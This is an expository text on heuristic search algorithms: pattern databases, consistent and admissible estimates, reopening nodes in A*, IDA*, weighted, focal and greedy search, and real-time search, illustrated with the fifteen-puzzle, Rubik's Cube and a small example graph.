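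Suppose we build a second table for tiles 5 to 8. If each table counts only the moves of its own tiles, we can add the two values without overshooting. Every move in a solution slides one tile, so it belongs to one group, and each group needs at least as many moves as its table gives. If the tables count all moves instead, the sum can overshoot, because the moves that bring tiles 1 to 4 home include slides of tiles 5 to 8 that the second table may count again. In that case we can safely use only the larger value.

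In *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, Felner, Korf and Hanan (2011) explain why the difference matters on larger boards. On the five-by-five board of the twenty-four puzzle, a table for six tiles and the gap would need more than 2.4 billion entries, and its values would nearly always be below the Manhattan distance of all the tiles. Four six-tile tables whose values can be added together cover all the tiles, and their sum is never below the Manhattan distance.

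They also tested a more flexible method, which stores the number of moves needed to bring home every pair and every triple of tiles. At each node, the program looks for the combination of pairs and triples that gives the highest safe estimate. This accounts for more of the ways tiles block one another than a fixed division into groups does, but the program has to solve a small optimisation problem at every node.

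### What a sharper estimate costs

Felner and colleagues compared these estimates on 1,000 random fifteen-puzzles, whose shortest solutions averaged 52.6 moves. They used iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), a variant that saves memory by keeping no open list. It repeats a depth-first search that ignores any node whose f is above a limit, raising the limit each time until it finds a solution. Like A*, it returns a cheapest path if the estimate is admissible.

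| Estimate | Average estimate at the start | Nodes generated | Seconds per puzzle | Memory for tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 36.9 | 401,189,630 | 53 | none |
| With linear conflicts | 38.8 | 40,224,625 | 10 | none |
| Fixed groups of 5, 5 and 5 tiles | 41.6 | 3,090,405 | 0.54 | 3 MB |
| Pairs and triples, chosen at each node | 42.8 | 707,476 | 5 | 2 MB |
| Pairs, triples and quadruples | 44.0 | 110,394 | 9 | 79 MB |
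| Fixed groups of 7 and 8 tiles | 45.6 | 36,710 | 0.028 | 577 MB |

Small improvements in the estimate save a great deal of searching. Linear conflicts raise the average estimate by less than two moves and cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten. With groups of seven and eight tiles, the search generates about 11,000 times fewer nodes than with Manhattan distance and runs about 2,000 times faster. The time falls by less because each node takes longer to process.

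The tradeoff is worse for the estimates that the program assembles at each node. Adding quadruples cuts the number of nodes by a factor of more than six, but the search takes 9 seconds instead of 5. A search using the groups of five generates 28 times as many nodes as one using the quadruples, yet runs about 17 times faster because looking up three numbers and adding them is quick.

On ten instances of the twenty-four puzzle, the search generated fewer nodes with pairs and triples than with fixed groups of six in nine cases, but it was faster in only one. The pairs and triples used 3 MB of tables instead of 244 MB, which would matter on a machine with little memory.

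A program could compute h* exactly by solving the original problem at every node. Russell and Norvig mention this possibility to show that accuracy should not be the only goal. The best estimate minimises the number of nodes multiplied by the time per node, and it usually lies well below h*.

### Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable positions, four million times as many as the fifteen-puzzle. In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) first considered adding up the edge pieces' distances from home and dividing by four, an estimate related to Manhattan distance that averages 5.5 moves. He calculated that IDA* with this estimate would need more than 250 years on his workstation to search to a depth of 18 moves.

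He then built three pattern databases, one for the eight corner pieces and two for six edge pieces each. They occupied 82 MB and took about an hour to compute. Because each twist moves both corners and edges, he could not add the three values, so he used their maximum, which averages 8.9 moves. With this estimate, a complete search to 18 moves would take less than four weeks. Korf found optimal solutions to ten random cubes, the first he knew of. One took 16 moves, three took 17 and six took 18. The easiest required 3.7 billion nodes and the hardest 1.02 trillion.

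The estimate is only about half of the true distance for most of these cubes, but it reduces the search by a factor of thousands. The corner table alone averages 8.76 moves, and adding the two edge tables raises this only to 8.88, yet Korf reports a significant gain in speed. A likely reason is that much of the search goes into positions with low estimates, which the average obscures. If every position had an estimate of 9, a search to 17 moves would equal a blind search to 8 moves, which generates 1.4 billion nodes. The real search generated about 122 billion. IDA* abandons positions with high estimates early, while positions with low estimates survive and produce more successors. Taking the maximum of the three tables helps because it replaces some of the low estimates with higher ones.

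Korf also proposed a rule of thumb that the search generates roughly n/m nodes, where n is the number of positions in the puzzle and m is the number of table entries, so doubling the table halves the search. For his tables the formula gives 250 billion nodes, and the ten cubes averaged 353 billion. Holte later pointed out complications in applying the rule.

The rule also assumes that lookups stay fast. Korf considered putting a larger table on disk, where his machine could have made about 100 lookups per second. With the tables in memory, his program processed 700,000 nodes per second. The table on disk would have had to be about 7,000 times larger to make up for the slower lookups, and disks at the time held only about ten times as much as memory.

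## Checking consistency and what A* can claim about efficiency

An estimate derived from a relaxed problem comes with a proof that it is admissible. An estimate from another source, such as a guessed formula, needs a separate proof. Admissibility concerns the cost of whole paths, but consistency can be checked one arc at a time, and a consistent estimate that is zero at every goal is admissible.

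### A test for one step at a time

An estimate is consistent if, for every arc from a node n to a node m,

h(n) ≤ c(n,m) + h(m),

where c(n,m) is the cost of the arc. In other words, no step lowers the estimate by more than the step costs. This is a triangle inequality with corners at n, m and the goal: the side from n to the goal cannot be longer than the detour through m. Straight-line distances satisfy it by geometry, since a road from n to m is at least as long as the straight line between them.

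An estimate that is zero at every goal is called goal-aware. A consistent, goal-aware estimate is admissible, for the following reasons:

1. Take any node n and a cheapest path from it to a goal, through n₁, n₂ and so on.
2. On the first arc, consistency gives h(n) ≤ c(n,n₁) + h(n₁).
3. On the second arc, it gives h(n₁) ≤ c(n₁,n₂) + h(n₂). Together, h(n) is at most the cost of the first two arcs plus h(n₂).
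4. Continuing to the end of the path, h(n) is at most the cost of all the arcs plus h at the goal. The arcs cost h*(n) and h at the goal is 0, so h(n) ≤ h*(n).

If no path leads from n to a goal, h*(n) is infinite, so h(n) cannot exceed it. The proof also needs the estimate to be goal-aware, meaning that it is 0 at every goal. An estimate of 10 at every node passes the consistency test on every arc, but it is 10 too high at the goal.

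The table applies the test to the four-node example graph, first with the original estimates and then with h(C) lowered from 3 to 1.

| Arc | With h(C) = 3 | With h(C) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S→A | 5 ≤ 1 + 4, holds | 5 ≤ 1 + 4, holds |
| S→C | 5 ≤ 3 + 3, holds | 5 ≤ 3 + 1, fails |
| A→C | 4 ≤ 1 + 3, holds | 4 ≤ 1 + 1, fails |
| C→G | 3 ≤ 4 + 0, holds | 1 ≤ 4 + 0, holds |

The original estimates are consistent and therefore admissible. The lowered estimate fails the consistency test on two arcs, but it is still admissible, because lowering an admissible estimate cannot make it too high. An estimate that fails the test may or may not be admissible.

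A local test helps most on large graphs. In the fifteen-puzzle, each slide costs 1 and moves one tile one square, so it changes the Manhattan distance by exactly 1, up or down. We therefore know the consistency condition holds for every solvable position without solving any of them.

Every relaxed cost also passes the test. One way to solve the relaxed problem from n is to step to m and follow the cheapest relaxed path from there, so the cheapest relaxed path from n costs no more than that. Dechter and Pearl give this as the reason almost all admissible estimates that people invent are consistent.

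### Why consistency makes reopening unnecessary

With a consistent estimate, f never falls along a path, because a step from n to m adds c(n,m) to g and lowers h by at most c(n,m). A* has therefore always found an optimal path to a node by the time it expands that node.

To see why, suppose A* selects n while g(n) is above g*(n), the lowest cost of reaching n. As in the proof that A* returns a lowest-cost path, some open node q on the lowest-cost path to n has g(q) = g*(q). By consistency, h(q) is at most the cost from q to n plus h(n). Adding g*(q) to both sides gives f(q) ≤ g*(n) + h(n) < g(n) + h(n) = f(n), so A* would have selected q before n.

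Another way to see this is to replace the cost of every arc with c(n,m) + h(m) − h(n). The heuristic is consistent exactly when none of these adjusted costs is negative. Along any path from the start, they add up to f at the end of the path minus h at the start, so A* ranks nodes as Dijkstra's algorithm would on the adjusted graph. Dijkstra's algorithm can settle each node once if no arc cost is negative, so A* can do the same if the heuristic is consistent. With h(C) = 1, the adjusted cost of A→C is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so the heuristic is inconsistent.

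A program with a consistent estimate can therefore ignore any new path to a closed node. Some variants depend on this. Frontier A*, for example, requires a consistent estimate because it saves memory by keeping no list of closed nodes.

### Running A* with an inconsistent estimate

With h(C) = 1, A* expands C twice.

| Node selected | Result | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S, f = 5 | A gets g = 1 and f = 5; C gets g = 3 and f = 4 | C (4), A (5) |
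| C, f = 4 | G gets g = 7 and f = 7 | A (5), G (7) |
| A, f = 5 | C's g drops from 3 to 2, and A* reopens it with f = 3 | C (3), G (7) |
| C, f = 3 | G's g drops from 7 to 6 | G (6) |
| G, f = 6 | G is a goal, so the search stops | empty |

A* still returns S-A-C-G at cost 6 after four expansions, as in the earlier run that reopened C. A program that never reopens nodes would ignore the lower-cost path to C when it expands A. Only G would then be open, and the program would return S-C-G at cost 7. The estimate is admissible, so the error comes only from not reopening C.

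Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, proved a limit on this error. Each arc from n to m contributes the amount by which h(n) exceeds c(n,m) + h(m), or 0 if it does not. The extra cost is at most the sum of these contributions along a cheapest path, leaving out the first arc. The first arc does not count because expanding the start always gives the next node its exact g. On S-A-C-G, the arc A→C contributes 4 − 2 = 2 and C→G contributes 0, so the returned path can cost at most 6 + 2 = 8. The program returned a path of cost 7.

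The limit can be far above C*. Valenzano and colleagues constructed a graph with an admissible estimate in which the cheapest path has six arcs of cost 1 each, but a search without reopening returns a path that costs almost 12. On longer versions of this graph, the cost of the returned path grows with the square of C*.

A program could also update the pointer of a closed node without reopening it. In the example, C's pointer would then move to A, and the program would return S-A-C-G even though it had recorded a cost of 7 for G. This does not restore the guarantee, because if the graph also had an arc S→G of cost 6.5, the program would select G at 6.5 and return that arc.

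### Odd and even cities

The 1968 paper on A* gives an example of how an estimate can become inconsistent. Suppose a program numbers cities in the order it discovers them, and uses the straight-line distance to the goal at odd-numbered cities and 1 at even-numbered ones. If no city is less than 1 km from the goal, this estimate is admissible.

City 1 is the start, with an estimate of 8. City 2 is 6 km away and has an estimate of 1, so its f is 7. City 3 is 3 km away and has an estimate of 5, so its f is 8. A* therefore expands city 2 first, although the estimate at the start already ruled out any route shorter than 8 km. That information is lost under the rule for even-numbered cities. The consistency condition fails between cities 1 and 2 because 8 is greater than 6 + 1.

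Hart, Nilsson and Raphael concluded from this that an estimate will usually be consistent if it applies the same calculation to measurable features of the state at every node. It will usually be inconsistent if it depends on something that varies independently of the state, such as a random number or whether a counter is odd, or if the calculation is more thorough at some nodes than at others. For example, a fifteen-puzzle program could look up a pattern database at some positions and use the Manhattan distance at the rest. Both estimates are consistent on their own, but one slide from the first kind of position to the second could lower the combined estimate by several moves.

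A technique called pathmax recovers some of the lost information. When A* expands n, it raises h(m) for each successor m to h(n) − c(n,m) if h(m) is lower. This is safe because the true remaining cost cannot fall by more than the cost of the step. In the example, city 2's estimate rises from 1 to 2 and its f from 7 to 8.

Pathmax does not make an estimate consistent, contrary to common belief, as Holte shows with a small graph. Node B is 99 from the goal, and A* can reach it through A at a cost of 2 or through C at a cost of 18. The estimate is 99 at A, 11 at C and 0 at B. A has f = 100, so A* reaches B through C first, and pathmax only raises B's f from 18 to 20. A* then expands B and any nodes beyond it with f below 100. When it finally expands A, it finds the cheaper path to B and has to expand all of them again.

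### What "A* is optimal" means for search effort

"A* is optimal" can mean that A* returns a cheapest path, which requires only an admissible estimate. It can also mean that no comparable algorithm does less work, a claim with a more complicated history.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael compared A* with rival algorithms that also always return a shortest path and use no information about the problem that A* lacks. By their 1968 theorem, such a rival must expand every node that A* expands, provided that the estimate is consistent and, in the theorem's simplest form, that f has no ties. Suppose a rival skips a node n with f(n) below C*. Its information doesn't rule out a goal at a distance of exactly h(n) beyond n. If there were such a goal, the rival would miss a path shorter than the one it returns.

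Four years later, in *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1972) credited Ron Colman of California State University, Fullerton, with noticing that their proof never used consistency. They concluded that the theorem held for every admissible estimate. Consistency seemed to matter only because it removed the need to reopen nodes.

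Dechter and Pearl showed in 1985 that the extended theorem is false. The argument depends on a rival algorithm having no better lower bound than h(n) on the cost from n to a goal, but a rival can sometimes infer from the estimates at other nodes that h(n) is too low. The following graph is a small version of their counterexample. The start has arcs to X at cost 1, to Y at cost 3 and to a goal at cost 10. X has a single arc, to Y, at cost 1. The estimates are h(X) = 20 and h(Y) = 1, and beyond Y is a large region with low-cost arcs, low estimates and no goal.

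A* expands the start and then Y, because Y has f = 4. Before it selects the goal, it must then expand every node beyond Y that it can reach with f below 10, and there could be thousands. A rival algorithm could expand the start and X instead. By the estimate at X, any path from X to a goal costs at least 20. An arc of cost 1 leads from X to Y, so any path from Y to a goal costs at least 19. No path through Y can cost less than 21, so the rival can return the path of cost 10 after two expansions. A* never expands X, whose f is 21, so it never finds the arc from X to Y that rules out the paths through Y.

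Dechter and Pearl proved that, when estimates are consistent, every algorithm guaranteed to find cheapest paths with admissible estimates must expand every node that A* reaches with f below C*. Their proof supposes that an algorithm skips such a node n, then adds a new goal connected to n by an arc of cost h(n). The path to this goal through n costs f(n), which is less than C*. Because the algorithm never expands n, it returns the same path as before, which is no longer the cheapest.

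A rival's failure on the altered graph counts against it only if the estimate is still admissible there, and consistency ensures that it is. The distance from any node m to the new goal is at least the cost from m to n plus h(n), which is at least h(m). In the graph with X and Y, where h is inconsistent, attaching a goal to Y at cost 1 would put X only 2 from a goal, although h(X) is 20. The estimate would then be inadmissible, so a rival's failure on that graph would not count against it.

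Dechter and Pearl also proved that no algorithm is best for all merely admissible estimates. A* keeps a weaker advantage on problems where some cheapest path has h below h* at every node before the goal. On these problems, any rival that skips a node A* has to expand must also expand some node that A* skips, as the rival above did with X. Dechter and Pearl regard such rivals as lucky because each exploits a peculiarity of one graph and does worse on others.

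The theorem for consistent estimates covers only algorithms that start at the start node and expand nodes they have already generated. It does not apply to bidirectional search, which also works backwards from the goal. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A**, add an assumption that the original proof left unstated: the competing algorithm must be deterministic and must get information about the graph only by expanding nodes. Otherwise it might not behave the same way on the altered graph used in the proof. The theorem would not cover a program that analysed the rules of a puzzle and proved that a region was a dead end.

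Holte and Zilles also found an error in another of Dechter and Pearl's results, about algorithms that return a cheapest path whenever A* does, even when the estimates are too high. Dechter and Pearl had concluded that, with an admissible estimate, these algorithms must expand every node that A* is certain to expand. Holte and Zilles constructed one that does not. The conclusion does hold for deterministic algorithms of this kind if, on every problem, the path they return costs no more than the one A* returns.

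### Ties

None of these results cover nodes whose f equals C*. The number of these nodes that A* expands depends on how it breaks ties. In 1968, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael expected such ties to be few in practice, because the ties would occur only near the end of the search.

*Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) shows that nodes with f = C\*, the optimal solution cost, can account for most of A\*'s expansions. In one example, A\* searches a grid in which every move costs 1, with the Manhattan distance as the estimate. The start opens onto a corridor that leads to the goal and onto a dead-end room, and every cell has f = C\*. Two versions of A\* both prefer the node with the smaller h, but they break the remaining ties differently. One takes the oldest node on the open list and expands 10 cells. The other takes the newest and expands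 27, because it explores the whole room first.

With a larger corridor and room, the same two versions expand 204 and 10,406 cells. Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result, so neither rule is better in general. If h is above 0 at every node other than a goal, multiplying it by any number below 1 makes the tie-breaking rule irrelevant. This doesn't save any work, because A* must then expand the nodes it could previously have skipped.

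Another algorithm may run faster than A* even when A* expands the fewest nodes. Holte mentions Fringe, which expanded more nodes than A* in published experiments but ran 25 to 40 per cent faster.

### How bad repeated expansion can get

Dechter and Pearl counted each node once, however often an algorithm expanded it. With an inconsistent estimate, the number of expansions can be much larger than that count. In 1977 Alberto Martelli described a family of graphs on which the number of expansions roughly doubles with every added node.

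*Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) traces the search on a member of this family with six nodes, numbered from n₅ at the start to n₀ at the goal. The cheapest path visits them in descending order, but n₄ has such a high estimate that A* tries every route through the other nodes first. After the start, it expands n₁, n₂, n₁, n₃, n₁, n₂ and n₁. It then expands n₄, finds cheaper paths to n₁, n₂ and n₃, and repeats the same seven expansions. In total, it expands five different nodes 16 times, including n₁ eight times. At this rate, a graph with 31 nodes would take more than half a billion expansions, while Dijkstra's algorithm would expand each node at most once. *Exponential-Binary State-Space Search* (2019) describes A* as exponentially less efficient than blind search in the worst case.

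This worst case is contrived. Felner and colleagues proved that it requires arc costs and estimates that grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose all arc costs are whole numbers, and let Δ be their greatest common divisor. Every time A* reopens a node, the node's g has fallen by at least Δ. If A* expands a node many times, its g must therefore have started far above its final value. A* can only have put off the cheaper path for so long if some node on that path had an estimate at least as large as the total fall in g. The estimate is admissible and A* expanded that node before the goal, so C* must be at least as large too. If A* expands N different nodes, the total number of expansions is therefore at most

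N + N × C*/Δ.

In a fifteen-puzzle with a 53-move solution, Δ is 1, so A* expands each node at most 54 times on average. Felner and colleagues know of no practical application in which the exponential case has occurred.

Martelli also proposed a remedy, algorithm B, which records the highest f among the nodes it has expanded so far. While any open nodes have a lower f, B ignores h and selects the one with the smallest g among those nodes. It expands each node at most once between increases in the recorded value, and the value can rise only when B expands a node for the first time, so B makes at most about N² expansions in total.

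Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues reduced this bound further in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019). Their method runs a series of searches, each with a limit on f and a budget of expansions. It adjusts the limit on f until it finds a solution or proves that the budget is too small, in which case it doubles the budget. When costs are whole numbers, the number of expansions grows at most in proportion to n log C*, where n is the number of nodes that the search can reach without f exceeding C*.

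Reopening is not an issue for IDA*, the memory-saving variant that Korf used on Rubik's Cube, because it keeps no list of closed nodes. It expands a node again for every path that leads to it, whether or not the estimate is consistent. Felner and colleagues recommend inconsistent estimates for such searches, because a high value at one node can raise low values nearby. If moves are reversible and cost 1, and a node has an estimate of 8, its neighbours must be at least 7 from the goal, even if their own estimates are 5. Passing values between neighbours in both directions greatly reduced the search effort of IDA* in their experiments, which included sliding-tile puzzles and Rubik's Cube.

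## Giving up guaranteed optimality to search less

A consistent estimate keeps A* from expanding a node twice, but A* must still expand every node it can reach with f below C*, and it keeps all of them in memory. On a large problem it runs out of time or memory before it selects a goal. One variant of A* uses less memory and still returns a cheapest path. Others return a path that may cost more, and only some of them limit the extra cost.

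### When the estimate is almost perfect

A better estimate leaves fewer nodes with f below C*. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) tested whether a very good estimate is enough to keep the search small, using planning problems in which every action costs 1. They assumed an estimate equal to max(h* − c, 0), where c is a small constant such as 1. For the harder planning benchmarks, nobody could compute such an estimate quickly unless P = NP, so it is better than any a designer could expect to have.

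One of the problems is Gripper, in which a two-armed robot carries balls from one room to another. The table gives the number of states A* must expand.

| Balls | Actions in the shortest plan | Expansions if h is 1 too low | Expansions if h is 3 too low | All reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 246 | 256 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 11,758 | 11,776 |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 | 376,806 | 376,832 |
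| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 | 10,092,544 |

The robot can take the balls in any order, so with an even number of balls, almost every state that has an even number in each room is part of some shortest plan. A perfect estimate gives all these states f = C*. An estimate that is 1 too low gives them f = C* − 1, so A* has to expand all of them, about half of all states. The states with an odd number of balls in each room lie on plans two actions longer than necessary. An estimate that is 3 too low gives these f = C* − 1 too, and A* then does almost as much work as a search without any estimate.

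The same thing happens in problems other than Gripper. In one, a robot arm has to move one block from the top of a tower to the bottom. If the estimate is 1 too low, A* must expand 32 states for a tower of 5 blocks, 17,045 for 10 blocks and 103 million for 15.

This seems to contradict a 1977 proof by the computer scientist Ira Pohl that, with a constant error, the number of expansions grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. However, Pohl's proof assumes a single goal and only one path to each node, so A* leaves the cheapest path only for short detours. In Gripper, carrying the same balls in a different order leads to the same state, and Helmert and Röger point out that all the common planning benchmarks have multiple paths to the same state.

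Helmert and Röger's result applies to algorithms that do nothing but expand nodes and consult an admissible estimate. A program that also treats the balls as interchangeable can solve very large Gripper problems quickly, and they recommend more work on such methods. In his 2022 tutorial *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Ruml argues instead that detecting such symmetries only repairs a poor description of the problem, and that the practical answer is to accept paths that are not the cheapest. Results on Gripper give him some support. Two leading planners that searched only for shortest plans solved at most 8 of the 20 standard tasks, while planners that could return any plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

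### Iterative deepening A*: the same answer with less memory

When memory runs out before time does, IDA* can still find the cheapest path. The algorithm, which Korf (1985) introduced in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, follows one path at a time and backs up when f exceeds a limit. The first limit is the value of h at the start node, and each later limit is the smallest f that exceeded the previous limit.

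On the four-node example graph, the first limit is 5. IDA* expands S, then A, then C by way of A. It stops at G, and at C on the direct arc from S, because f is 6 on both paths. The next limit is therefore 6, and in the second round IDA* finds G at cost 6. If it tries A before C in both rounds, it makes six expansions in total, whereas A* makes three.

The limit never exceeds C*. While it is below C*, the cheapest path contains a first node whose f is above the limit. IDA* reaches that node because it has followed the path up to there, and the node's f is at most C* because the estimate is admissible. The next limit is the smallest f above the current limit among the nodes IDA* reached, so it is also at most C*. Any path IDA* returns costs no more than the current limit, so it costs C*.

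IDA* stores only the path it is following, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the solution. However, it repeats work because every round starts from the beginning. In a tree where each node has b successors and each round goes one level deeper, IDA* generates the last level once, the level above it twice, and so on. The total number of nodes generated is at most 1/(1 − 1/b)² times the size of the last level, which is 4 times for b = 2 and 1.23 times for b = 10.

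Korf ran both algorithms on 100 random fifteen-puzzles, using Manhattan distance as the estimate. A* solved none because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 nodes. IDA* solved all 100, with a median time of 30 minutes. It also ran faster than A* on the same puzzles, despite generating more nodes, because it has no lists to maintain.

IDA* repeats much more work on two kinds of graph. In the first, nearly every node has a different f, as with road lengths. A round may then add only one new node, and a search of N nodes takes about N²/2 expansions. In the second, many paths lead to the same node. In a chain of 31 nodes with two arcs from each node to the next, A* expands each node once, but IDA* may have to follow all of the more than a billion paths from one end to the other.

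Today the estimate often takes more memory than the search. *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Batching Heuristic Operations in Depth-First Heuristic Search* (2025) describes a version of IDA* that works on many branches at once, so a graphics processor can compute their estimates together. The search's memory still grows only in proportion to the solution length, but a pattern database for all twelve edge pieces of Rubik's Cube takes 500 GB.

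### Weighted A*: at most w times the cheapest

IDA* does nothing about the number of nodes with f below C*. To avoid expanding them, a search has to risk missing the cheapest path. The simplest way is to multiply the estimate by a constant w greater than 1, an idea that goes back to Pohl (1970). The score becomes

f(n) = g(n) + w × h(n).

Suppose a step costs 1 and lowers h, the estimated cost to the goal, by 1. In A*, that step leaves the score unchanged, so a node near the goal has no advantage over one near the start. In weighted A*, the step lowers the score by w − 1, so the search tends to continue forward instead of going back to compare alternatives.

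On the example graph with w = 3, the search runs as follows.

| Node selected | Result | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S, f = 15 | A gets f = 1 + 12 = 13; C gets f = 3 + 9 = 12 | C (12), A (13) |
| C, f = 12 | G gets g = 7 and f = 7 | G (7), A (13) |
| G, f = 7 | G is a goal, so the search stops | A (13) |

Weighted A* returns S-C-G at cost 7 after two expansions. It never expands A, so it misses the cheapest path, which costs 6. The same happens here for any w above 2. With w below 2, the search expands A first and finds the cheapest path.

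If h is admissible, the path that weighted A* returns costs at most w × C*. The proof changes only one step of the proof for A*:

1. Some open node q on a cheapest path has an exact g, as before.
2. The score of q is g*(q) + w × h(q). Since w is at least 1, this is at most w × (g*(q) + h(q)), which is at most w × C*.
3. When weighted A* selects a goal, the goal's score is the cost of its path, because h is 0 there. That score is no higher than q's, so the path costs at most w × C*.

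With w = 3 the limit is 18, far above the 7 that the search returned.

Multiplying a consistent estimate by w usually makes it inconsistent. In the example, the step from A to C costs 1 but lowers the weighted estimate from 12 to 9. As Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025) note in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, weighted A* can still leave closed nodes closed if h was consistent before the multiplication. The search may then expand a node whose g is too high, but g is never more than w times its lowest possible value, so the limit still holds.

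Pohl's formula remains competitive with newer methods. Ruml reports a test on 1,652 planning tasks in which every method had to return a plan that cost at most 1.5 times as much as the optimal one. Weighted A*, which uses Pohl's formula, solved 995 tasks, and the best of five newer methods solved 1,025.

### Tightening the guarantee as the search runs

When weighted A* stops, its open list can give a better guarantee on the path it found. By the first step of the proof, some open node on a cheapest path has an unweighted f of at most C*, so the smallest unweighted f on the open list is also at most C*. In the example, that smallest value is g + h = 5, at A, so no path costs less than 5. The path found, of cost 7, is therefore at most 7/5 = 1.4 times as expensive as the cheapest, compared with the factor of 3 guaranteed before the search.

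Hansen and Zhou, in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, let the search continue after it finds a first path. Their algorithm keeps the best path found so far and skips every node whose unweighted f is at least as high as that path's cost. In the example, it expands A, finds the cheaper path to C and expands C again, which gives a path of cost 6. The open list is now empty, so this path must be the cheapest. The search took four expansions instead of the three that A* needs, but it found its first path after two. A program with an unknown time limit can stop the search at any point after that and still have a path and a limit on its excess cost.

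Focal search uses the same lower bound to limit which nodes it may select, and a separate rule to choose among them. Let f_min be the smallest unweighted f on the open list. If the search selects only nodes with f ≤ w × f_min, any path it returns costs at most w × C*. It can choose among these nodes by any rule, including an estimate that is often too high. However, it may not select the node with f = f_min. The limit then stays where it is, and the search cannot select a promising node slightly above it until the limit rises.

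In *Probabilistic Focal Search*, Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) reduced such delays by having the search select the node with the smallest f on a random 30 per cent of its selections. They tested this on Korf's 100 fifteen-puzzles with three kinds of move cost and values of w from 1.05 to 2. With each run limited to five million generated nodes and five minutes, ordinary focal search solved 44.3 per cent of cases and the randomised version 83.6 per cent. On one hard puzzle, the randomised version reduced node expansions from 444,774 to 43,972.

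The gain disappears when the limit is not what slows the search. In a problem of sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping part of it, the initial limit already exceeded the cost of the solution, and the random selections raised the number of expansions from 147 to 177.

### Greedy best-first search: no limit at all

As w grows, g matters less to the ranking. Greedy best-first search drops g and always expands the open node with the smallest h, as Doran and Michie's Graph Traverser did. On the example graph, greedy search goes from S to C, because 3 is less than 4, and returns the path of cost 7.

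Greedy search has no bound on the cost of the path it returns, even with a consistent estimate. If the arc from S to C cost 1,000, all the estimates would still be consistent, and greedy search would still go to C first and return a path of cost 1,004. Weighted A* with w = 3 would give C a score of 1,009 and A a score of 13, and would find the path of cost 6. On a finite graph, greedy search always finds a path if one exists. On an infinite graph, it may follow an endless path along which h stays low and never return to the other paths.

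Shperberg and colleagues divide the work of a search into finding a solution and proving how good it is. Greedy search only finds a solution, so it is often very fast. But it can be slow when it enters a region where h is misleadingly low, because it has to expand the whole region before it leaves. In Ruml's sliding-tile example, greedy search expanded 801 nodes when every slide cost 1, but 93,010 when the cost of sliding a tile was the inverse of its number. In the second case, the search could make many low-cost moves before their total cost matched that of one high-cost move that h had not accounted for. Ruml's remedy is to rank nodes by the estimated number of steps to the goal instead of the cost of those steps, since the number of steps is closer to the amount of searching left.

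### Dynamic weighting: more weight early, less near the goal

Weighted A* uses the same w throughout the search. In *Computational Issues in Heuristic Problem Solving*, Pohl instead reduced the weight with depth. His score is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) + e × (1 − d/N) × h(n),

where d is the number of steps from the start to n and N is the number of steps in the solution. At the start, the weight on h is 1 + e, which drives the search deep quickly. At depth N it is 1, the same as in A*, so small differences in cost count again where the search chooses its last steps. Beyond depth N, a program can drop the extra term.

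On the example graph, weighted A* and dynamic weighting return different paths for some weights. The lowest-cost path has three steps, so N = 3. Weighted A* with w = 2.2 gives A a score of 9.8 and C a score of 9.6, so it expands C first and returns the path of cost 7. Dynamic weighting with e = 1.2 also starts with a weight of 2.2, but A and C are both one step from the start, where the weight has fallen to 1.8. Their scores are 8.2 and 8.4, so the search expands A first and finds the path of cost 6. With e = 2, dynamic weighting expands C first and returns the path of cost 7, as weighted A* does with w = 3.

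The path that dynamic weighting returns costs at most (1 + e) × C* if h is admissible. Dechter and Pearl derive this from their general bound, by which the cost is at most the highest f along any one path to a goal. Take a cheapest path:

1. At any node on it, g*(n) + h(n) is at most C*.
2. The factor 1 − d/N is at most 1, and h(n) is at most h*(n), which is at most C* on this path. The extra term is therefore at most e × C*.
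3. No f on the path exceeds C* + e × C*, so the cost of the returned path does not exceed it either.

Pohl applied the method to the travelling salesman problem, where N is easy to find because every tour has as many steps as there are cities. In the fifteen-puzzle, a program has to guess N. A wrong guess can make the search slower or the path longer, but it doesn't affect the limit, since the proof needs only that the factor is at most 1. Dechter and Pearl point out that other factors would work equally well, such as 1/(1 + d), which also shrinks with depth but doesn't require N.

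### Real-time search: committing to a move

All of these methods find a complete path before taking the first step. A robot that has to move immediately, or a program with a fixed time for each move, cannot wait that long. *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1987) borrows a solution from chess programs, which look a limited number of moves ahead, evaluate the positions they reach and then make a move they cannot take back.

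For a problem without an opponent, the procedure has four steps:

1. From the current node, follow every path for a fixed number of steps, called the lookahead.
2. Score each node at the end of a path by f = g + h, with g counted from the current node. A goal reached earlier gets its g as its score.
3. Find the lowest score and make the first move towards it.
4. Repeat from the new node.

The program makes only one move before looking ahead again, because the scores contain estimates and a different second move may score best in the next round.

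How far ahead the program looks determines which estimates it uses. Suppose that h(A) in the example graph is again too high, at 7 instead of 4. With one step of lookahead, A scores 1 + 7 = 8 and C scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the program moves to C, which commits it to a path of cost 7. With two steps, the path through A leads to C with a score of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the path through C reaches G with a score of 3 + 4 = 7. The program moves to A and goes on to complete the path of cost 6, because it used h(C) instead of the faulty h(A). A* returned the path of cost 7 with the same estimates because it uses h(A) to decide when to expand A.

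Looking further ahead can also lead to a worse move. Suppose that h(A) is back at 4 and h(C) is 7 instead of 3. One step of lookahead gives A a score of 5 and C a score of 10, so the program correctly moves to A. Two steps give a score of 9 through A and 7 through C, so it wrongly moves to C, because the second step replaced a good estimate with a bad one.

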